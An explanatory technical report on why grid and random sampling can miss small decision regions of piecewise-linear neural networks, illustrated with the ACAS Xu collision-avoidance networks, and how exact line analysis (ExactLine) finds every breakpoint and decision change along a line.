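# What finite sampling misses in a neural network's decision boundary, and what exact analysis along lines shows

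## Decision boundaries, piecewise-linear networks and the aircraft example

A neural network that classifies images or steers a machine takes in a list of numbers and picks one answer from a small set, such as "cat" or "dog", or "turn left" or "turn right". Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where that answer changes. In an aircraft controller, the boundary determines how close another plane can get before the command changes from "carry on" to "turn", so engineers want to know where it is. They usually look for it by sampling, which means running the network on a finite set of inputs, most often the points of a regular grid, and drawing a coloured map of the answers. The map is exact at the grid points but interpolated between them, so it can miss a small area where the answer is different.

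For piecewise-linear networks, a large family, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) introduced an alternative to sampling in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their procedure, ExactLine, determines a network's output at every point on a line segment. They tried it on a network built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and on one line found a stretch of "strong left" commands that a sampled plot of the same line had missed. In related work, they extended the computation from lines to flat two-dimensional patches.

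### Scores, answers and regions

Such a network outputs a numerical score for each possible answer, and a simple rule outside the network picks the answer with the best score. For image classifiers, the best score is normally the highest, but for the aircraft networks it is the lowest.

A decision region is a set of inputs to which the network gives the same answer. The decision boundary is where two answers tie for the best score. The answer assigned at an exact tie is a matter of convention and rarely matters, since the boundary ordinarily has no thickness. Inputs that share an answer need not form one connected region. For example, a network may output "weak left" over a wide area that contains a small island of "strong left". In this report, a pocket is a small decision region like this island, surrounded by a different answer.

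### How the usual plot is made

One could draw the decision regions of a two-input network on paper. Real networks have more inputs, five in the aircraft case and thousands for a photograph, so a plot can show only a slice, which is a line segment or flat two-dimensional patch of the input space. The simplest way to get a slice is to vary two inputs and fix the others. A slice can also change many inputs together. If one photograph fades gradually into another, every pixel changes in fixed proportion to the others, so the blends form a line segment in the input space.

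One chooses a range for each of the two free inputs, lays a grid over those ranges, runs the network once at each grid point, and colours the cell around that point according to the output. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) drew their plots for ACAS Xu this way in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The ownship, the aircraft that carries the system, sits at the centre and flies in a fixed direction. Each point of the plot is a possible position of the other aircraft, the intruder, whose heading is also fixed, and the colour at that point shows the command the ownship would receive.

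The two free inputs in these plots are the distance and angle to the intruder, which the plots convert into positions on a map. A line in the input space along which only the distance changes appears as a ray from the ownship, and a line along which only the angle changes appears as an arc around it. A boundary that is straight in the network's input space can therefore look curved on the map.

The colouring also makes the sampling look more thorough than it is. Each cell is filled with a single colour, but the network was run at only one point in it. With a fine enough grid, the cells merge into what looks like a complete picture of the slice.

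### Why these networks are piecewise linear

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and adds a constant. Mathematicians call a weighted sum plus a constant an affine function; its graph is a straight line or, with more inputs, a flat plane. If units did nothing else, stacking them would be pointless, because an affine function of affine functions is again affine. So each hidden unit also applies a simple non-linear step. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

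ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which made the ACAS Xu networks a standard test case for verification, calls these the active and inactive cases.

A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to show what follows. Let the units compute

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1),

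and let the output be the score s = h₁ − 2h₂. When x is below 0, both units are inactive and s is 0. Between 0 and 1 only h₁ is active, and s = x. Above 1 both are active, and s = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The graph is flat, then climbs to a peak of 1 at x = 1, then falls. It consists of three straight pieces, which meet at the breakpoints x = 0 and x = 1.

The same reasoning applies to a network of any size. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or replaces it with zero. Both operations are affine, so the whole network, however deep, computes a single affine function on all inputs that produce that pattern. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ such patterns (usually far fewer occur), so finitely many affine functions describe it completely.

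In a network with two inputs, a first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line across the input plane, where its weighted sum equals zero. A second-layer unit receives piecewise-linear inputs, so its switching line is straight within each region cut out by the first layer but may bend where it crosses into the next. By the last layer, the plane is divided into polygons, and the network computes an affine function on each. The functions of neighbouring polygons agree along their shared edge, so the output is continuous, although its slope can change abruptly there.

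These polygons, or their counterparts in higher dimensions, are the linear regions of the network, and a network with finitely many of them is piecewise linear. Like ReLU, the other common layers of an image classifier (convolutions, max-pooling and batch normalisation) are piecewise linear. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reported that nearly all the leading image-recognition models then bundled with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, were piecewise linear. Networks with smooth activations, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, are not piecewise linear.

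### Linear regions and decision regions

Linear regions differ from decision regions, and confusing them makes the exact methods hard to follow. To illustrate the difference, we can give the small network a second score that always equals 0.5 and choose the answer with the higher score. The answer is then A where s exceeds 0.5, and B elsewhere.

| Piece | Active units | Score s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
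| x below 0 | none | 0 | B |
| x from 0 to 1 | h₁ | x | B up to 0.5, then A |
| x above 1 | h₁ and h₂ | 2 − x | A up to 1.5, then B |

The function has breakpoints at x = 0 and x = 1, while the answer changes at 0.5 and 1.5. The answer stays B at the first breakpoint and A at the second. The formula changes at a breakpoint, but the answer does not necessarily change there. Once the pieces are known, simple algebra gives the boundary, by solving x = 0.5 on the middle piece and 2 − x = 0.5 on the last. The exact methods rely on finding the pieces first and then the boundary.

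In two dimensions, two answers tie along a straight line within a linear region, because both scores are affine there and so is their difference. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, illustrate this with a small two-answer network whose boundary is a single straight line inside each linear region and bends only where it passes from one region to the next. With five answers, several straight segments may meet inside one linear region, but each answer still occupies at most one convex polygon there, because the inputs where its score exceeds the other four form an intersection of half-planes.

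A single linear region cannot contain a pocket of "strong left" surrounded by "weak left", because the "weak left" part would have a hole and so would not be convex. Every such pocket therefore has a crease of the network running through it or along its edge. In the toy example, the pocket of A runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and contains the breakpoint at 1. A method that finds every breakpoint on a line therefore cannot miss a pocket that the line crosses, however narrow.

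Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in common use, no two of them equivalent. Some are based on which units are active, others on the function the network computes. These can give different regions because bends from separate units sometimes cancel. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden units, and an output equal to max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Both units switch at zero, but the output is x, which has no bend, so only the definitions based on active units divide the line there. Either kind of definition works for locating decision boundaries, because an unnecessary division adds a little work without changing the computed boundary.

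### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that warn aircraft of an impending collision and tell them how to avoid it. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute the horizontal manoeuvres in advance and stored the results in a table. Julian and his co-authors report that, even after heavy thinning, the table listed about 120 million situations with five scores each and took up over two gigabytes, too much for certified avionics hardware. They trained a neural network to approximate the table, which cut the storage to 2.4 megabytes but made each decision about fifty times slower. They then replaced the large network with 45 small ones, only one of which has to run at a time.

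Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them take only a few discrete values and determine which network runs; the remaining five are that network's inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give these ranges:

| Quantity | Role | Range or values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | input | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Bearing of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | input | −π to π radians |
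| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | input | −π to π radians |
| Speed of the ownship | input | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | input | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | selects the network | nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | selects the network | five values |

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time values. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 in all. (Julian and his co-authors describe layers of 45 units, but the networks that Katz and colleagues analysed, and that later researchers adopted, have 50.) The usual plot fixes the previous advisory and the time, so it shows a single network. It also fixes the intruder's heading and both speeds, so it covers only part of a two-dimensional slice of the five-dimensional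 input space.

The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, but in their 2018 description, Julian and his co-authors say it chooses the highest. The difference appears to be one of sign, between a cost to minimize and a value to maximize. Anyone who runs the published networks and picks the highest score will get the worst-rated advisory.

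Katz and colleagues describe these research networks as an early prototype. No aircraft depends on them, because the system in operation uses certified lookup tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). The same paper calls the 45 networks the most widely used reference implementation in the literature and compares five of them with the table point by point. Those five matched the table in 92 to 99 per cent of the situations where its entry is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where its entry is a turn. An average over all situations would hide much of that gap, because "clear of conflict" fills a large and fairly uniform part of the table, while the turns occupy narrower regions with more complicated borders.

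Replacing the table with networks changed what a test can establish. The table is finite, and because a real encounter seldom matches an entry exactly, the system looks up the nearest one. Checking every entry therefore checks every advisory the table can return. A network instead computes a new set of scores for every combination of distance, angle and speed, including those between the tested points. Katz and colleagues published a plot of a head-on encounter and warned that it came from a finite set of samples, so other inputs might still produce a wrong advisory and possibly a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) acknowledge in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulated flights have the same limitation, because even millions of encounters are a finite number.

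## Why a finite sample can miss a region

Testers choose sample points either at random or on a regular grid. If the points are random, elementary probability gives the chance that they all miss a region of a given size.

### Random points

Suppose a decision region takes up a share p of the input volume, and a tester draws N points independently and uniformly from that volume. Each point misses the region with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and all N points miss with probability

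(1 − p)^N.

To hit the region at least once with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs this quantity to be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)). For small p, −ln(1 − p) is very close to p, so

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3.

| Share of the volume, p | Points for 95% confidence | Points for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
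| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

A tester who draws 1/p points will hit the region once on average, but will miss it entirely about 37 per cent of the time.

A region can fill a tiny share of the volume without being narrow. In a network with five inputs, a region that spans a tenth of each input's range fills (1/10)⁵, or 0.00001, of the volume, and finding it takes about 300,000 points. If it spans a hundredth of each range, finding it takes about 30 billion. A network that takes colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and a region that spans 99 per cent of each input's range fills only 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about four parts in a hundred trillion.

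### What a clean sample establishes

The same formula bounds the failure rate when N random runs produce no failure. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, the highest failure rate at which N runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

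*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to tests in which evaluators send prompts to an AI model and count harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57 per cent. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a 313-prompt test will produce no harmful outputs 73 per cent of the time. Reducing that probability below 5 per cent takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest test suite in the comparison has 2,100.

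The bound covers only the frequency of failures among inputs drawn the same way as the sample. After 3 million runs without a failure, a network might still give a wrong advisory on one input in a million. Those inputs could lie anywhere, including at close range, where a wrong turn matters most. If real encounters are concentrated there, the failure rate in flight would be far higher than in a uniform sample.

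A test that finds no failures is also informative only if the tester can recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. Similarly, someone testing an aircraft network needs to know the correct advisory at each sampled input. The rule of three does not apply to a regular grid, because grid points are not independent random draws.

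### Grid spacing and dimension

If grid points on a line are spaced h apart, every interval of length h or more contains one, but a shorter interval can fall between two neighbouring points. With more inputs, a box whose sides are all at least h long must contain a grid point, but a box with even one shorter side can miss every point, however long its other sides are.

A grid of samples can miss a round region wider than the grid spacing. If the spacing is h along each of n inputs, the centre of a grid cell is h√n/2 from the cell's corners, so a ball centred there can be almost h√n across without containing a sample. This limit is 1.41 times the spacing in two dimensions and 2.24 times in five.

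Halving the spacing doubles the number of points along each input, so it multiplies the total by 2ⁿ for n inputs. The factor is 4 for a two-dimensional slice, 32 for the five inputs of an aircraft network, and 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits, for the small photograph.

A grid with 100 points for each of the five inputs to one ACAS Xu network would need ten billion runs. Neighbouring points on the distance-to-intruder axis would still be about 600 feet apart, and halving the spacing on every axis would raise the count to 320 billion. A plot of a two-dimensional slice can use a much finer grid, but only because it holds the other three inputs fixed.

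### The largest empty box

Some arrangements of points can do better than a grid, but every finite arrangement leaves gaps. If each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the whole input space has volume 1. The first coordinates of any N points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into at most N + 1 stretches. The lengths of these stretches add up to 1, so the longest is at least 1/(N + 1). The slab of all inputs whose first coordinate lies strictly inside that stretch contains none of the points, and its volume is at least 1/(N + 1).

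Sosnovec (2017) observes in *A note on minimal dispersion of point sets in the unit cube* that if the cube is divided into N + 1 equal parts, any N points leave at least one part empty.

Mathematicians call the volume of the largest empty box the dispersion of a point set, counting only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Bukh and Chao (2020), in *Empty axis-parallel boxes*, proved that any N points in d dimensions leave an empty box of volume at least

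(2d / eN) × (1 − 4d / N^(1/d)),

where e is about 2.718. For ten billion points in five dimensions this comes to 2.9/N, almost three times the slab bound. In two dimensions the best possible arrangement is known quite closely. For large N, its largest empty box has an area between about 1.50/N and 1.89/N.

Random points do somewhat worse than the best arrangement. In *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points*, Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues (2019) showed that the largest box containing none of N random points has an average volume of at least ln(N)/(9N) and at most (9d/N) × ln(eN/d), where d is the dimension. To prove the lower bound, they cut the cube into equal slabs and considered how many random points it takes to put one in every slab, which is known as the coupon collector's problem. Towards the end, most points land in slabs that already contain one, so filling every slab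 takes many more points than there are slabs.

These results allow a comparison for ten billion points in five dimensions:

| Arrangement | Volume of the largest empty box |
|---|---|
| Regular grid, 100 points per input | 0.01 |
| Independent random points | on average, at most about 0.0000001 |
| Any arrangement at all | at least about 0.0000000003 |

The grid does badly because its ten billion points share only 100 different values of the first coordinate. If the points are at the centres of their cells, a slab one hundredth of the range wide fits between two neighbouring values and spans the full range of the other four inputs. A network could therefore give a wrong advisory throughout a narrow band of distances, whatever the angles and speeds. It would be wrong on 1 per cent of its inputs and still give the expected advisory at every grid point.

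For compact regions, the same grid does better than random sampling. It has a point in every box whose sides are all a hundredth of the range, while ten billion random points miss any particular box of that size about 37 per cent of the time. The better design therefore depends on the region's shape, which the tester does not know in advance.

One remedy is to add points where random sampling left gaps. In *Minimal dispersion on the cube and the torus*, Arman and Litvak (2024) scatter random points, then place one more in each box those points missed. This gives a better guarantee than random points alone can give, but it works because they know which boxes they need to hit, and a tester has no such list of a network's decision regions.

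Dimension affects these bounds much less than it affects the size of a grid. Trödler, Volec and Vybíral (2025), in *Lower bounds on the minimal dispersion of point sets via cover-free families*, proved lower bounds on the number of points needed to leave no empty box with volume greater than ε. For sufficiently small ε, these bounds grow almost in proportion to the dimension n, whereas halving a grid's spacing multiplies its number of points by 2ⁿ. The bounds grow more slowly because they fix the box's volume rather than its width. In thousands of dimensions, a box of appreciable volume must span nearly the whole range of nearly every input, so guaranteeing that no such box is empty does little to ensure that the sample reaches small pockets.

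### Why no spacing is safe by itself

A piecewise-linear network can have a pocket, a region where its answer differs, inside a box that contains no sample points, without changing its answer at any sampled point. The next section constructs a small network with a pocket that a grid misses. Because the sampled answers are the same whether or not the pocket exists, they cannot show whether it is there. To choose a safe spacing, a tester needs more information about the network, such as a bound on how fast its scores can change between points.

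Sotoudeh and Thakur note that nobody knows what sampling density would catch all the dangerous behaviour in ACAS Xu, and they call this unacceptable for a safety-critical system.

A common response is to refine the grid until the picture stops changing. Suppose that on a line from 0 to 1 the answer is "weak left" everywhere except between 0.301 and 0.309, where it is "strong left".

| Grid spacing | Number of points | Grid points nearest the pocket | Pocket found? |
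|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.3 and 0.4 | no |
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.3 and 0.35 | no |
| 0.025 | 41 | 0.3 and 0.325 | no |
| 0.0125 | 81 | 0.3 and 0.3125 | no |
| 0.00625 | 161 | 0.30625 | yes |

Four successive grids agree with one another, but all are wrong. Halving the spacing keeps every point of the old grid, so on a line, half the new grid's points are certain to agree with it. The new points rule out some wider pockets, but a pocket narrower than the latest spacing could still lie between grid points.

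In numerical simulation, refining the grid until the result stops changing is a sensible check when the quantity of interest is smooth and its error shrinks at a known rate. The error in a plot of which of five advisories a network chooses has no such rate, so the plot can stay the same under refinement until a sample point happens to land in the small region where the advisory differs.

### Refining where neighbours disagree

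Adaptive refinement adds points only where the answer seems to change. Wang, Grosu and Telea, in *Computing Fast and Accurate Maps for Explaining Classification Models*, use a simple version to draw decision regions faster. They divide the image into square blocks and run the classifier once for each block, at the central pixel. If the blocks above, below, left and right all have the same answer, the program fills the block with that answer. If any of them differs, it splits the block into four and repeats the comparison, down to single pixels if necessary.

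This method works very well for locating a boundary that the first samples have already revealed. Wang and his co-authors tested it on a 256 by 256 pixel map for a classifier of handwritten digits, starting from only 64 blocks. They report that 8 of the 65,536 pixels differed from a map computed pixel by pixel. In most of their tests, the method was several times faster than computing every pixel. The gain was smallest on maps with very irregular boundaries, where the program had to split many more blocks. On one such map, it saved only about 15 per cent of the computing time.

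The method assumes that every decision region is thicker than a starting block. Wang and his co-authors defend this assumption by arguing that a classifier needs fairly smooth boundaries to generalise from its training examples, but acknowledge that exceptions could exist. In a map 2,000 pixels wide with 32 blocks along each side, the blocks' central pixels are about 62 pixels apart, so an island 60 pixels across can sit between them. If the surrounding blocks all have the same label, the program fills them in without checking the pixels inside, unless refinement along a nearby boundary happens to reach the island.

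In the line example, an adaptive method that starts with 11 points stops without finding the pocket, because the network assigns all 11 to the same class. Uniform refinement would have reached the pocket on the fifth grid. Adaptive refinement can therefore do worse than the slower uniform method when a pocket is isolated.

A map with this low error rate could still miss a whole region, because losing an island of eight pixels would produce the same score as eight scattered errors along a boundary. The reference map also used only one input per pixel, so the comparison could not detect a pocket that both maps missed.

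A classifier's confidence can fall near a pocket even where its answer stays the same, but a sharp enough pocket would change neither the answer nor the confidence at the surrounding sample points. Wang and his co-authors tried two variants that used confidence as well as the answer. One used confidence to decide where to cut a block, and was about as accurate as the simple method but slower. The other interpolated confidence from the starting blocks without any refinement, and mislabelled between 1.5 and 6 per cent of the pixels, all along decision boundaries.

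### Islands that the projection creates

The maps in those experiments were decision boundary maps rather than flat slices. Such maps are meant to show a classifier's behaviour across a whole set of images in one picture. A program first places each image on a plane, keeping similar images close together where possible. A second program, trained to reverse that step, turns each pixel of the plane into a synthetic image. The classifier labels that image, and the label determines the pixel's colour.

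Such a picture must leave out most of the input space. *DeepView* (2019), which introduced one of these mapping methods, points out that a whole high-dimensional classifier cannot fit into two dimensions, and that an unguided projection would lose a drastic amount of information. The projection can also add islands to the map that don't exist in the input space, which is the opposite error to missing a pocket.

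Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, show this by changing the projection while keeping the classifier fixed. One map arranges images by pixel values, and the other by Shapley values, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output. They measure map accuracy, the share of images that land on a part of the map whose colour matches the classifier's prediction.

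| Images | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy, pixel values | Map accuracy, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 (aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The projection produced most of the small islands that made the classifier look badly fragmented in the first map of the house-number data. Those islands disappeared in the second map, which used a different projection of the same classifier. Changing the projection slightly reduced map accuracy on the other two datasets, so it does not help in every case.

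Some islands reflected real differences between images. In the second house-number map, the digits 3 and 7 each occupied several separate areas, and Watkin and colleagues found that these held bright digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on bright ones. When they trained a classifier with a filter that kept only the edges of the digits in those two classes, accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points. They had to check the underlying images to tell real islands from false ones. Even a real island may connect to another area elsewhere in the full input space, because the map shows only one surface through that space.

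Another check is to send a pixel's synthetic image back through the projection, generate a new image from the resulting position, and see whether the classifier gives both images the same label. Wang and colleagues did this for a neural network on three datasets. The label stayed the same for 17 to 30 per cent of pixels with one mapping method, and for 3 to 9 per cent with another. The fast maps scored almost the same as the full ones, so the projection caused the instability, not the skipped blocks. A fast map can therefore match the full map almost exactly even when the full map represents the classifier poorly.

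The colouring rule can also remove regions from the map. Watkin and his co-authors describe a version that takes several samples in each pixel and colours the pixel by the most common answer. An extra sample might then land in a pocket but not change the colour, because another answer is more common in that pixel. The pocket would not appear unless the map also showed how strongly the samples agree. Their own experiments used one sample per pixel.

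Each point in a flat slice is an input with known coordinates, so the slice avoids the distortions of projection. When a sampled slice shows an island, the network classifies the sampled points inside it differently from those around it, but the island's outline between sampled points is a guess.

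## How a network is analysed exactly along a line, and what it costs

A piecewise-linear network's behaviour can be computed exactly along a line through its input space, including between samples. Sotoudeh and Thakur designed ExactLine to find the breakpoints by working through the network one layer at a time, so the method depends mainly on what each kind of layer does to a straight line.

### What each layer does to a line

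Call the end points Q and R. Every point between them has the form

Q + α(R − Q),

where α is the fraction of the way from Q to R. It is 0 at Q and 1 at R. For a small colour photograph, Q and R are lists of 3,072 numbers, but α is still a single number.

An affine layer maps a straight segment to another straight segment and preserves proportions, so the point a third of the way from Q to R maps to the point a third of the way from the image of Q to the image of R. The layer therefore adds no breakpoints. Convolutions are affine, and so is batch normalisation after training.

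A ReLU layer can add breakpoints. Let Q and R now stand for the ends of the segment as it enters the layer, and look at unit number i. Its input changes at a constant rate, from Qᵢ at one end to Rᵢ at the other, and the unit switches on or off where that input equals zero. Solving Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ) = 0 gives

α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

If this fraction lies between 0 and 1, the segment has a breakpoint there. Otherwise the unit stays on or off along the whole segment and adds no breakpoint. Each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the segment, so it crosses zero at most once, and a layer of d units adds at most d breakpoints. Sorting the breakpoints by α gives the pieces of the segment.

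### A loan example

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the calculation with a made-up network for loan applications. It takes an applicant's age and income, in thousands of dollars, and returns an approval score and a premium to add to the standard price of the loan. It has one affine layer and one ReLU layer:

approval score = ReLU(−1.7 × age + 1.0 × income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2.0 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

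An applicant is 20 years old and earns $30,000. She expects her income to rise steadily to $50,000 by age 30, and wants to know how the network will classify her during that time. Her age and income over those ten years form the line segment from Q = (20, 30) to R = (30, 50).

The first unit's input rises from −1 at Q to 2 at R, so it crosses zero at α = 1/3. The second unit's input falls from 4 to −2, so it crosses zero at α = 4/6 = 2/3. These are the only two breakpoints.

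| α | Age | Income ($1,000) | First unit's input | Second unit's input | Approval score | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Between neighbouring rows, every quantity changes at a constant rate, so the four rows completely describe the network on this line. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose score exceeds 0.5. The score rises from 0 to 1 on the middle piece, so it passes 0.5 halfway along, where the applicant is 25 and earns $40,000. Running the network only at Q and R and drawing a straight line between the two scores would put the crossing at age 22.5, where the true score is still 0.

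### Later layers

A second ReLU layer needs more care, because its inputs no longer change at a constant rate along the whole line. Add to the loan network one more ReLU unit, whose input is the approval score minus the premium. At the four points in the table, that input is −4, −2, 1 and 2. It changes sign only on the middle piece, where it goes from −2 to 1 and so reaches zero two thirds of the way along. The middle piece covers the part of the line from 1/3 to 2/3, which puts the new breakpoint at

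α = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9,

or an age of about 25.6. Applying the ReLU formula to the whole line at once, from −4 to 2, would have given 2/3, which is wrong.

ExactLine therefore applies each later layer to each existing piece separately. If a piece runs from α₁ to α₂ on the input line and a unit crosses zero at a fraction β of the way through it, the new breakpoint is at α₁ + β(α₂ − α₁). This holds because the earlier layers are affine on the piece and so preserve proportions. Sometimes the earlier layers map a whole piece to a single point, for instance because all their units are off there, so the later layers receive a constant and cannot divide that piece further.

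Sotoudeh and Thakur's program keeps a list of breakpoints, storing for each one its α, the layer that produced it, and the output there of the last layer computed so far. After the network's final layer, the list contains every breakpoint on the line and the final scores at each.

Max-pooling layers, common in image classifiers, replace each small window of numbers with its largest number. Along a piece, every number in the window changes at a constant rate, so the program follows the line until a different number becomes the largest, marks a breakpoint there, and continues. If a ReLU comes next and all the numbers in a window are negative, a change in which one is largest doesn't affect the output, because the ReLU turns them all into zero. A combined routine for the two layers skips such changes.

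### Reading the answers off the pieces

To find where the answer changes, take one piece and two answers, A and B. Both scores are affine on the piece, so their difference is too. If A leads by D₀ at the start of the piece and by D₁ at the end, the two scores tie at the fraction

D₀ / (D₀ − D₁)

of the way through, provided D₀ and D₁ have opposite signs. If the signs are the same, neither answer overtakes the other on that piece.

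The comparison needs only the scores at the two ends of a piece. If A has the best score at both ends, it has the best score throughout, because each score changes at a constant rate and a rival that overtook A could not fall behind again. If different answers win at the two ends, a third may win in between. Suppose A's score falls from 1 to 0 along a piece, B's rises from 0 to 1, and C's stays at 0.6. A wins at the start and B at the end, but C wins from 0.4 to 0.6 of the way through. A program that checked only the tie between A and B would report one change of answer, at the midpoint, and miss C. It has to track which answer has the best score along the piece, as it does for a max-pooling window. Each answer can have the best score on at most one stretch of a piece, so with five advisories a piece contains at most four changes. For the aircraft networks, where the lowest score wins, the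 same calculation works with the signs reversed.

### A small network that fools a grid

The same steps find a pocket that a grid misses. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden units, which combine into

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.42) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.43) + ReLU(x − 0.44).

Below x = 0.42, all three units are off and g is 0. The first unit switches on at 0.42, and g rises to 0.01 at x = 0.43. There the second unit switches on, and its weight of −2 makes g fall as steeply as it rose. At x = 0.44, g is back at 0, and the third unit switches on and cancels the remaining slope. The graph of g is therefore a flat line with a small triangular bump. Suppose answer A has a constant score of 0, answer B has a score of 100g(x) − 0.5, and the higher score wins.

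The network's answer is A at every point on evenly spaced grids of 11, 21 and 51 points. The 51-point grid comes closest to detecting the bump, with points at 0.42 and 0.44, where the bump starts and ends. B's score is −0.5 at every point on all three grids, so a tester who recorded the scores as well as the answers would still see a flat line.

On a grid of 101 points, the answer is B only at 0.43. A plot would colour the cell around that point, from 0.425 to 0.435, which happens to be exactly as wide as the pocket. The same cell would be coloured if the pocket were a tenth as wide, or almost twice as wide.

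ExactLine finds the breakpoints 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44 from the ReLU formula. Together with the ends of the line, they give five points at which to compare the scores:

| x | Score of A | Score of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | A |
| 0.42 | 0 | −0.5 | A |
| 0.43 | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| 0.44 | 0 | −0.5 | A |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | A |

On the first and last pieces, A's score is higher at both ends and therefore throughout. Between 0.42 and 0.43, B's score rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and passes A's halfway, at 0.425. Between 0.43 and 0.44, it falls again, dropping below A's at 0.435. So B's score is higher only between 0.425 and 0.435.

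We can narrow the pocket by replacing 0.42 and 0.44 with 0.43 − w and 0.43 + w, and the factor 100 with 1/w. The pocket is then w wide. A grid needs about 1/w points to guarantee that one lands in the pocket, but ExactLine still finds three breakpoints and compares scores at five points, unless w is so small that rounding errors matter. The amount of computation ExactLine needs depends on how often the network bends along the line, not on the pocket's width.

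### How many pieces a line can have

How often a network bends along a line depends on its size and its weights. In the first ReLU layer each of d units adds at most one breakpoint, which makes at most d + 1 pieces. In the second layer each unit can add one breakpoint inside each of those pieces, which makes at most (d + 1)² pieces, and so on. After l layers the limit is (d + 1)^l, which Sotoudeh and Thakur write as order d^l. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove the version for layers of unequal width: with n₁, n₂, …, nₗ units, a line has at most

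(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (nₗ + 1)

pieces. For an ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 units, this comes to 51⁶, or about 17.6 billion. That is far below the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive units, a number with 91 digits, but it would still be hopeless in practice.

Some networks do bend exponentially many times. If a function's graph rises to a peak and falls again, like a tent, feeding its output into a second copy of the function produces a graph with two peaks. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks and adds only a few units. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a construction of this kind by Matus Telgarsky, which produces a sawtooth graph with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 units, or more than a million teeth from 64 units. But the construction depends on precise weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the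 weights and constants, the graph became far simpler.

They also proved that in a network with random weights, such as one that has not yet been trained, the average number of pieces on a stretch of line is roughly proportional to the length of the stretch times the number of units. For a given number of units, making the network deeper does not make the average grow exponentially. The informal reason is that a typical unit switches many times only if its input repeatedly crosses one particular level along the line, which is unlikely with random weights. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints, and the layers' contributions add up instead of multiplying as they would in the worst case.

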